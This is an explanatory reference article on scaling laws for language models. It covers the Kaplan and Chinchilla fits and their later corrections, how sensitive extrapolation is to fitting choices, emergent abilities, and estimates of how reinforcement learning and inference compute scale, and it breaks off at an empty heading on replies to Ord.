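# Claims of new scaling dimensions in AI, and how much evidence they carry

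## What is a scaling law, and what would count as a new scaling dimension?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to an input such as computing power, data or model size. Researchers fit the formula to a series of small training runs and use it to predict the performance of a larger, much more expensive run. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early example for language models in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues revised it in 2022 in the paper known as Chinchilla. Such formulas have shaped training plans ever since.

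Those two papers dealt with model size, the amount of text, and the computing that the two together require. Laboratories have since announced other inputs that improve results when developers spend more on them. Such an input is a new scaling dimension if developers can increase it over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) with predictable gains that the same spending elsewhere would not give. The distinction matters to forecasters because developers can keep spending on a new dimension year after year, while a one-time improvement changes a forecast only once.

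### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, short units that are often a word or a piece of one. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. In it, the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text and code from the ones before it. This produces the base model, which *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes as an approximation of the distribution of its training data. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well.

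The standard measure of pretraining is the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or 4 in this example. Chang's lecture slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, give both formulas.

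Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model's network. Training a standard transformer, the network design behind most current language models, takes about six operations per parameter per token. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) adopts this rule from Kaplan. By this rule, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

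### The power law

The simplest scaling law for pretraining has this form:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It exists because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way, so no model can predict every token. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Extra compute can lower only the part of the loss above the floor, L − E, which is called the reducible loss.

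Moving E to the left and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α·log C, a step that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes. This is a straight line with slope −α, which is why scaling plots use logarithmic axes. The line is straight only after subtracting the floor, E, but many papers fit a straight line to the raw loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that for Pythia, a family of openly released models, leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two and the error of the fit by almost an order of magnitude.

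If α = 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, removing about 11% of what remains. Suppose a model's loss is 2.4 and the floor is 1.9, the value that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) subtract in their experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss to about 2.35. Halving the reducible loss requires multiplying the compute by 2^(1/α), as Zhao and Ren (2026) derive in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, which is a factor of about a million at α = 0.05.

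Published exponents vary a lot, and 0.05 is towards the low end. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts typical literature values near 0.05, and reports 0.044 for its own data with no floor or 0.065 with a fitted one. Gundlach's team measured 0.093 and cites 0.154 for Chinchilla, which used different data and a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). At 0.154, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. Readers therefore can't compare one laboratory's slope with another's unless they also know the floor, data and tokenizer behind each.

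The law also holds only over a limited range. Zhao and Ren place that range between a plateau at very small scale, where the model does little better than guess, and a second plateau near the floor. The exponent may also change within that range. The runs in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fit better with an exponent of about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale than with a single value.

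### Efficiency gains, steeper exponents and new inputs

Suppose a laboratory finds a training recipe that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute. In the formula, 3C replaces C at every scale, so the reducible loss is multiplied by 3^(−0.05), or about 0.95. This is an efficiency gain, a one-time reduction that leaves the slope of the line unchanged. A different discovery might raise α, say from 0.05 to 0.06, so that the benefit grows with every further increase in compute. The table gives the reducible loss as a fraction of its starting value for both recipes, starting from the same compute budget.

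| Growth in compute | Old recipe, α = 0.05 | Threefold efficiency gain | Exponent raised to 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 10× | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 1,000× | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000× | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The efficiency gain helps more than the steeper exponent until compute has grown 243-fold, and at a thousandfold the two columns are still almost equal. One impressive large run therefore cannot show which of the two a laboratory has found. They differ in their compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one. The multiplier stays at 3 for the efficiency gain, but for the steeper exponent it rises from about 1.6 after a tenfold increase in compute to 4 after a thousandfold and 16 after a millionfold.

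Most known improvements seem to belong in the middle column. Chen and colleagues give the example of Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training). Earlier work reported that Muon improved compute efficiency by 40% across scales. Gundlach's team removed post-2017 refinements of the transformer, first one at a time and then together, and found almost no change in the exponent. Most single refinements gave less than a twofold gain.

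Five successive threefold efficiency gains would multiply to a factor of 243 and reduce the reducible loss to 0.76 of its starting value without extra compute. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) interprets the C in the formula as "logical compute", an abstraction that omits many details of how a real system does the work, so the same law can remain in use as those details change. But someone has to discover each gain, and multiplying their individual estimates tends to overstate the combined gain. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined changes were equivalent to a 7.9-fold increase in compute, while the product of the individual estimates was 21.7.

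Steeper exponents are rarer, and researchers disagree about how rare. The best historical candidate is the move from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another, to the transformer. Gundlach's group found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Using an early form of the transformer, they extrapolate the gap to a factor of 352 at 2023 compute budgets. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and they describe the 352 figure as sensitive to the LSTM exponent, so the evidence that the gap widens with scale is much stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

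Chen and colleagues report newer cases, chiefly networks that grow deeper during training. Their best variant had a multiplier of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21, and they project 2.7 at 10^25. The rise from 1.55 to 1.8 is consistent with a steeper exponent, but the projection assumes nearly four orders of magnitude more compute than their largest run.

Liu and Gore (2026) argue the opposite in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They hold that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of present language models, with reducible loss falling as C^(−1/6), and that details of data and architecture change only the coefficients. One such mechanism is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it can keep separate, and the overlaps cause errors. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that doubling a model's width roughly halves this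 error. The power law would break down once the width equals the vocabulary size.

An older family of explanations starts from the data. In Zhao and Ren's version, a model learns a pattern the first time it sees it, and the remaining error comes from patterns too rare to have appeared yet. If the frequency of patterns falls with rank as r^(−ζ) and their importance for prediction as r^(−β), the exponent for data is (β − 1)/ζ. On this account, a different mix of text could change the slope. If Liu and Gore are right, better data would only improve efficiency. They call their view a hypothesis that still needs verification, and the results of Chen's team count against its stronger form if they hold at larger scale.

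Even a steeper exponent is a better return on an input that developers already buy. A new input changes the formula in another way, by adding a term or a variable. The law that Hoffmann and colleagues popularised already has two inputs:

L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, p and q are fitted constants. If D is fixed and N grows, the loss falls towards E + b/D^q. Only more data can lower it past that level, and in this sense data is a separate dimension. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives that when a developer splits a compute budget well between the two, both terms fall at the same rate and the formula reduces to the simple power law, with exponent pq/(p + q). If p and q are both one third, the exponent is one sixth, as in Liu and Gore. To claim a new dimension is to claim that there is another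 limit, which more parameters, text and pretraining compute would not lift as efficiently as the new dimension does.

The same work can look like a growing efficiency gain or a constant one, depending on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. The series gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

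### Why a benchmark score extrapolates differently

Laboratories seldom publish losses. They publish scores, such as the share of problems that a model solves, and a score cannot pass 100%. RL results commonly follow an S-shaped curve, for which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the form

R = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^γ)

R0 is the score before RL, Rmax is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the score is halfway between them, and γ is the steepness of the curve. Suppose R0 is 20%, Rmax is 80% and γ is 1. Three runs using 0.1, 1 and 10 times Cmid would then score about 25%, 50% and 75%. These points lie on a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Extending that line to a run using 100 times Cmid predicts a score of 99%, but the curve gives 79%.

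A power law is easier to extrapolate than an S-curve. Its slope is the same throughout the range where it holds, so a forecaster who has measured it anywhere in that range can roughly predict the effect of the next tenfold increase in scale. On an S-curve, the slope changes along the curve, and points from the middle tell a forecaster little about the ceiling. A steady fall in loss also produces a sudden jump in a score as the model passes the steep middle of the curve, and that jump is easy to mistake for a new scaling dimension.

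Researchers often combine the two shapes. The traditional method, according to *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), fits a power law from compute to loss and then an S-curve from loss to score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) skips the loss and fits a saturating S-curve from pretraining compute to the best scores that models attain. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in the training budget, provided the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. This condition limits the result's use for claims about new inputs, which usually change much more than the budget. Some scores do not rise steadily with scale, as *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) points out.

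### Five tests for a scaling dimension

The five tests below are this reference's own synthesis and do not come from a standards body or any single paper. They apply equally to a laboratory's claim of a new dimension and to a sceptic's claim that one is exhausted.

1. **The input can grow over several orders of magnitude.** A setting with a best value, such as the size of each adjustment during training, fails here, because going past the best value makes the model worse. A short range also proves little when exponents are small: at α = 0.05, doubling the compute changes the reducible loss by about 3%, which ordinary variation between runs might hide.

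2. **The gain is predictable in an out-of-range test.** A curve fitted to small runs has to predict a larger run that played no part in the fit. Chen and colleagues did this when they trained a model of 7.4 billion parameters with eight times the compute of their largest fitted run and found its loss on the predicted curve. Distance matters. The small-scale laws of Lourie and colleagues held over about one order of magnitude, but further out, independent fits to the same kind of runs drifted apart, because each had a different estimate of the floor. In their comparison of two transformer layouts the eventual winner depended on whether the two fits shared a floor.

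3. **Equal spending on known inputs would not give the same gain.** The comparison has to cover the whole bill, including any compute spent on generating data or on extra attempts, and the older method deserves equally careful tuning. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations of training settings per model size, no scaling law was visible at all; with 256 they obtained an accurate one. A neglected baseline can make almost any novelty look like a dimension.

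4. **The gain does not saturate early.** "Early" here means within budgets that developers could plausibly reach. For an S-shaped curve the evidence has to include runs beyond the midpoint, since the steep part looks much the same whether the ceiling is near or far.

5. **The gain carries over to tasks not used in the fit.** For pretraining, loss is a fair stand-in for ability as long as the data stay the same: Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models of equal loss then have equal capabilities, even across different architectures. Changing the data breaks the link. An RL curve measured only on the kind of task that the model practised does not meet this test, however smooth it is.

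Even pretraining compute, which nobody disputes is a scaling dimension, does not pass all five tests cleanly. Its record on loss is strong over many orders of magnitude, but Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. A proposed new dimension should not have to meet a higher standard than pretraining, so the tests are better read as matters of degree. It also matters whether a claim has failed a test or the runs that would decide it are unpublished, as is often the case with commercial laboratories.

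### The candidates

Laboratories and researchers have proposed several inputs as new scaling dimensions. One is reinforcement learning after pretraining. Another is inference compute, the compute a trained model uses to answer, whether by reasoning longer or by making several attempts at the same problem. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) see a growing role for learning during inference. Other proposed inputs are data curation, which means selecting, filtering, mixing and deduplicating text, and synthetic data, which a model writes or rewrites. The most recent candidates are agent swarms, in which many copies of a model work on one task at the same time and exchange messages, and long runs in realistic environments.

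## How reliable have published scaling laws been?

Claims about these newer inputs get much of their credibility from the scaling laws for pretraining. Researchers have published data on those laws since 2017, and rival teams have refitted and corrected them. The broad finding that loss falls smoothly with scale has held after every correction, but the exponents, and the advice that laboratories took from them, have been less reliable.

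### The first laws

In 2017 Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained models for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large samples of data. In each field, error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponents ran from about 0.07 to 0.35, with language modelling at the low end. Better model designs lowered the error but left the exponent almost unchanged. This was an early sign that most improvements are efficiency gains.

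Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to transformers in 2020. Their models ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted exponents of about 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute. With an exponent of 0.076, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by about 16%. The fitted formulas were pure power laws with no floor, so they implied that loss eventually approaches zero. Kaplan's team knew that the trends could not continue indefinitely, and calculated that at around a trillion parameters their formula for compute would predict a loss below the minimum given by their formula for data.

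The influential part of the paper was its advice on how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan's team found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute. A developer with ten times the compute would then train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. That is fewer than two tokens per parameter, as *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) points out in its history of these revisions.

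### Why Chinchilla gave different advice

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revisited how best to split compute between model size and training data. They estimated the split in three ways, using more than 400 training runs on models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

1. They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted, for every compute budget, which run had the lowest loss. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
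2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large sees too little text before the budget runs out, so the losses at each budget form a U-shaped curve. The lowest points of the nine curves gave an exponent of 0.49.
3. They fitted the two-input formula, L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q, to all the runs at once and calculated the best split from the fitted constants. This gave an exponent of 0.46.

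With an exponent near one half, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. At the largest compute budgets of the time, this meant roughly 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's own largest model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about one token per parameter. Hoffmann's team therefore trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of that size, on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tasks, and by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

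The fitted formula shows what was wrong with Gopher. The table uses the constants that Hoffmann's team published: E = 1.69, a = 406.4, b = 410.7, p = 0.34 and q = 0.28.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Model-size term, a/N^p | Data term, b/D^q | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

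Gopher's extra parameters lowered its loss by about 0.03, and its shortage of text raised the loss by about 0.09.

The comparison also tested the prediction out of range, because Gopher's compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. A much smaller model did better than Gopher, but Hoffmann's team trained only one new model at that budget, so the result doesn't establish that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio.

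Developers soon abandoned Chinchilla's ratio anyway, because it minimises only the cost of training, not because of errors in the fit. A company that answers hundreds of millions of requests a day also pays to run the model, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* treats this as a change in what developers wanted to minimise, which seems right. Chinchilla's formula also assumes that no text is repeated, so training that repeats text needs a different formula.

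### The dispute over Kaplan's "bug"

When compute increases a thousandfold, the best model size grows 155-fold under the C^0.73 law and 32-fold under the C^0.50 law. Both teams had trained similar networks on similar text, so at least one had made a mistake.

Hoffmann's team suspected that the learning-rate schedule had skewed the results of Kaplan's team. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment during training. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the planned end of a run, and the final small adjustments reduce the loss noticeably. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all models, designed for a run of about 130 billion tokens. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end at that point. Anyone who relies on these mid-run losses will therefore underestimate what a model can learn from less text.

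A version of this explanation attracted wide attention in 2026. Diogo Almeida, who had worked on language-model optimisation at OpenAI when the first law appeared, wrote in a blog post that the law was wrong because of a bug. A Chinese account of the post, 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, relays his argument that the shared token budget left the large models with too little data, and that the falling learning rate flattened every curve towards the end of training, so more data looked useless. According to its headline, the industry also wasted a fortune in compute.

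Experiments from 2024 count against the schedule as the main cause. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's law on two open datasets and looked for the choices that separated it from Chinchilla's. They found three:

- Kaplan's team had not counted the compute in the last layer, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary and does a large share of a small model's work.
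- Their warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its full value, took up too much of the training of small models.
- They had not tuned the optimizer separately for each scale.

With these three corrected, the result agreed closely with Chinchilla's. Careful decay of the learning rate was not essential, and according to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* even a constant rate reproduced the Chinchilla law. In their slides, Porian and colleagues also note that Kaplan's original exponent was 0.88 and became 0.73 only after post-processing.

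Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap between the two studies to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, six layers and 512 numbers per token, the table has about 26 million parameters, compared with 19 million in the rest of the network. In a model of GPT-3's size, the table is well under 1% of the total. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study using Kaplan's counting method and small scale, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

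These errors distorted small models most and faded as models grew, which changed the exponent and therefore the advice. An error that affected all sizes equally would have left the advice intact. The missing compute and parameters can fairly be called a "bug", but the experiments largely ruled out the schedule, which Almeida blames. There is no sign of bad faith. Almeida admits that he overlooked the problem himself and asks only for a corrective note on the paper.

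### The error in Chinchilla's own fit

Chinchilla contained a mistake too. The first two of Hoffmann's methods gave optimal model sizes of 67 and 63 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, but the fitted formula gave 40 billion, or about 60 tokens per parameter.

In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data points from a figure in Hoffmann's paper and fitted the formula again. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* reports that the published constants matched the reconstructed data poorly, even after allowing for noise in the reconstruction, and contradicted the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Hoffmann's team probably had about 400 data points, and intervals that tight would have required hundreds of thousands.

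The cause was a small mistake in the fitting code. 新智元 explains that Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the fitting procedure stop too early. The team acknowledged the mistake. The corrected formula agrees with their other two methods, so the replication strengthened Chinchilla's advice.

The refit changed the long-range forecast much more. It raised the floor on loss from 1.69 to about 1.82 and the exponent for data from 0.28 to about 0.37. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.94 and the refit predicts 1.97, a difference of only 2%. At 10^27 FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, the original constants give a loss of about 1.77, which is below the refit's floor and therefore, according to the refit, unreachable with any amount of compute.

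### How fitting choices move an extrapolation

The loss floor is hard to estimate because the training runs researchers can afford end well above it. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026), a review of the field by the AI researcher Lilian Weng, presents scaling laws as a framework for dividing compute between model size and data. It also discusses how tricky the laws are to fit and includes a toy simulation. A simple calculation can show how sensitive the framework is to the fit.

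Suppose the true law has a loss floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15. Researchers train three models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and get losses of 3.20, 2.76 and 2.45. They don't know the floor, so they assume one, subtract it from the losses and fit a straight line to the logarithms. They then extend the line to a thousand times the compute of their largest run, where the true loss is 1.97.

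| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | Largest error on the three runs | Predicted loss at 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.9% | 1.64 |
| 1.5 | 0.126 | 0.2% | 1.90 |
| 1.7 (true) | 0.150 | 0.0% | 1.97 |
| 1.9 | 0.186 | 0.4% | 2.05 |

All four curves pass within 1% of every run. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* reports that different random starting values can change a model's loss by up to 4%, so real data would not distinguish between the curves. Yet their predictions range from 1.64, which is below the true floor, to 2.05. Even lowering the loss from 2.05 to 1.90 would take a developer nearly 50 times the compute on the true curve. More runs over a wider range would narrow the spread of predictions, but the range has to be extended with more expensive runs.

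Readers often cannot check such choices from the published papers. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, a 2025 survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, covers more than 50 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 describe their trend with a power law, and most omit details needed to reproduce the fit. In their own analysis, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer found that changing such details can alter a study's conclusions.

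There is also some evidence that scaling laws can be reliable. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* finds transformer families similar enough that a law from one family, combined with a single model from another, can sometimes accurately predict the performance of the second family's larger models. That would be impossible if fitted laws were mostly noise.

### From loss to performance on tasks

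A scaling law can predict a model's loss accurately without predicting what the model can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) re-examined existing results on 46 tasks and found that performance followed a simple trend that could be extrapolated on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance worsened with scale, jumped, fluctuated, reversed direction or showed no trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on a different body of text, could change the pattern.

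Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict partly because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose training raises the probability of the right answer from 30% to 35%, and that of one wrong answer from 25% to 40%. The model's loss on the right answer has fallen, but it now chooses the wrong one.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, published in December 2025, gives a more favourable picture. A team at Apple carried out 130 training runs, on models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 popular benchmarks. They left out loss altogether and related scores directly to compute:

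−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, Q rises from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and then 75%. A simple power law thus produces the S-shaped curve seen in benchmark results.

The Apple team fitted this formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the results of held-out runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Their predictions were off by two percentage points on average and by at most 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They argue that the traditional method, which predicts loss and then uses it to predict benchmark performance, does worse because the errors of the two steps compound.

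The Apple result is good evidence for short forecasts on tasks that models have already begun to solve. It is weaker evidence against Lourie's finding, because twelve popular benchmarks are a narrower sample than 46 tasks and a factor of 6.7 is less than one order of magnitude. The team also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above guessing, which removes the region where a sudden rise would begin. Their formula had a lower average error than a more flexible one that allows a bend in the curve, but the flexible formula predicted better on six of the 12 benchmarks.

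Post-training complicates the link further. Zhang and colleagues fitted S-curves to the best scores of earlier post-trained models, then checked whether later models stayed within the limits those curves set. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models that did so was within two percentage points of the expected share. On difficult mathematics problems, the limit kept rising. Base models were already near the limit on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and on following instructions. Better post-training is the most likely reason the mathematics scores rose, although the data cannot separate it from other changes in how developers build models. The study compared old and new models only where their compute overlapped, so it provides evidence about whether a law lasts over time, but little evidence about whether it holds for larger compute budgets.

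Loss and everyday usefulness can therefore diverge. In 2024, when the press reported that scaling had stalled, Interconnects' *Scaling realities* argued that scaling still worked at a technical level but that the average user saw slower improvement.

### Are emergent abilities artefacts of the metric?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance but scores jumped once models were large enough. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted them. If such jumps are common and real, scaling laws fail for the new abilities that forecasters most want to anticipate.

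Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a task requires a ten-token answer, and a model earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p scores about p^10. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The jump disappears if the model earns partial credit for each correct token. In a large collection of tasks, Schaeffer's team found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

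But some jumps remain when researchers change the metric. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores on several benchmarks stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, then began to rise. They saw the same pattern with metrics that give partial credit. According to the Apple paper, both kinds of jump may exist. The evidence is consistent with both, since different tasks may behave differently.

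Even where Schaeffer's explanation is correct, it only partly helps forecasters. Many real tasks are all-or-nothing, because a single mistake, such as one wrong line in a program, may cause failure. To forecast success on such a task, a forecaster has to measure a smoother quantity in small models and know how to convert it into the final score. According to the Apple paper, OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by predicting the average of the logarithm of the pass rate from models trained with a thousand times less compute. The average changed smoothly with scale, although results on individual problems sometimes got worse.

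### Laws whose data are withheld

Outsiders could correct these laws because the necessary information was public. Besiroglu's team relied on the points in a published figure, while Porian's team relied on a description of Kaplan's method and openly available text on which to repeat it. Neither check is possible when a laboratory publishes only a line on a chart, with no units and no list of runs. Kaplan and Hoffmann led strong teams that explained their methods openly, yet their errors went uncorrected for two years or more. Unpublished laws probably contain at least as many errors, although a laboratory about to spend heavily on a forecast has its own reasons to test it.

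Unpublished scaling laws can still be useful evidence, even though published ones have contained errors. Kaplan's exponent for model size was wrong, yet loss kept falling as models grew, and Hoffmann's fitted law ranked Chinchilla above Gopher despite its faulty constants. A forecaster can reasonably give weight to the direction of an unpublished trend and to predictions within about a factor of ten of the runs behind it. The exponent, the floor and any prediction a thousand times beyond the data deserve much less weight. They would deserve more if the laboratory disclosed the range of its runs, its formula, how it counted compute and parameters, and whether it retuned the training settings at each scale. A laboratory unwilling to disclose these details could publish a numerical prediction before a large run and the result afterwards.

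## Does reinforcement learning after pretraining scale?

The public case for reinforcement learning (RL) as a scaling dimension began in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published a chart showing o1's score rising steadily with RL compute, but it didn't publish the data, so nobody else can refit the curve. Outside analysts have tried to estimate its slope, and other teams have run their own open experiments.

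### How training on checkable tasks works

RL for reasoning needs tasks whose results a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests.

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, in line with its probabilities.
2. A verifier, often a short program, scores each attempt, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
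3. Training adjusts the parameters so that attempts with above-average scores become more probable and the rest less so.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, so the average score is 0.25. Each right attempt then gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. So a useful task is neither too easy nor too hard for the model at that point in training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently dropped a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

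The model also learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, it gets feedback on every token of text, whereas in reinforcement learning it gets a single judgment on the whole attempt. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates that in o1-era training, a model gained less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens on the longest chains of reasoning.

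### OpenAI's two charts

OpenAI's o1 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), contained two charts of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American school students, with one attempt per problem. The first plots accuracy against train-time compute, which OpenAI equates with reinforcement learning. The second plots it against test-time compute, the inference compute that o1 spent on reasoning. Accuracy rises smoothly in both. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining.

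Both compute axes are logarithmic and neither has numbers, so readers can see that accuracy rose as compute multiplied, but not how much compute OpenAI used. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* argues that the two axes probably cover very different amounts of compute, since a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars once on training but not on every answer. A straight line on a logarithmic axis also means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor again. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, many people have misread the results for this reason.

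OpenAI later showed a similar training chart for o3, the successor to o1. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the chart's axis must show RL compute alone, because if it showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 from highly incomplete pretraining. On this reading, o3 was trained with ten times as much RL compute as o1.

### Ord's estimate of the slope

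In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares the slopes of the two o1 charts, each of which he takes to span a factor of about 100 in compute. Over that range, the score rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so Ord concludes that RL alone would need a 10,000-fold increase in compute to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

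The exact figure depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through the two rounded RL scores gives about 4,300-fold, and an S-curve between 0 and 100% gives about 11,000-fold. The o3 chart gives a figure in the same range. According to Ord, the score on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew about 10,000-fold.

Released models allow a rougher check of Ord's rule that ten times the RL compute improves performance about as much as three times the reasoning tokens. He finds that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, and that o3 needs about three times as many to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks, one of software repair and one of science questions. The second comparison fits the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times the RL compute of o3, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

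Ord then converts RL compute into pretraining compute. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model in the series used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Such a step is equivalent to about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, according to two earlier estimates. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, a comparable step through RL would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. This conversion is the weakest part of his argument because it combines rough slopes from different tasks, and one of the two earlier estimates, by Jones (2021), comes from programs that play board games.

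According to Ord, RL somewhat improves answers of a given length, but it also makes much longer reasoning useful. In his example, the reasoning became about 30 times longer, and the extra length contributed far more than the improvement at fixed length. This matters for costs because a developer pays for RL once but pays for longer reasoning with every answer.

Even so, Ord thinks RL has been good value, because developers started with almost no RL compute. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in RL compute adds to the total cost of training.

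| RL compute before the increase, as a share of pretraining compute | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.8× |
| 100% | 5.5× |
| 1,000% | 9.2× |

Ord's rule gives about the same gain in every row in the middle of the curve. In October 2025, Ord judged that leading laboratories were close to the third row and that cheap RL scaling was nearly over.

### Replies to Ord

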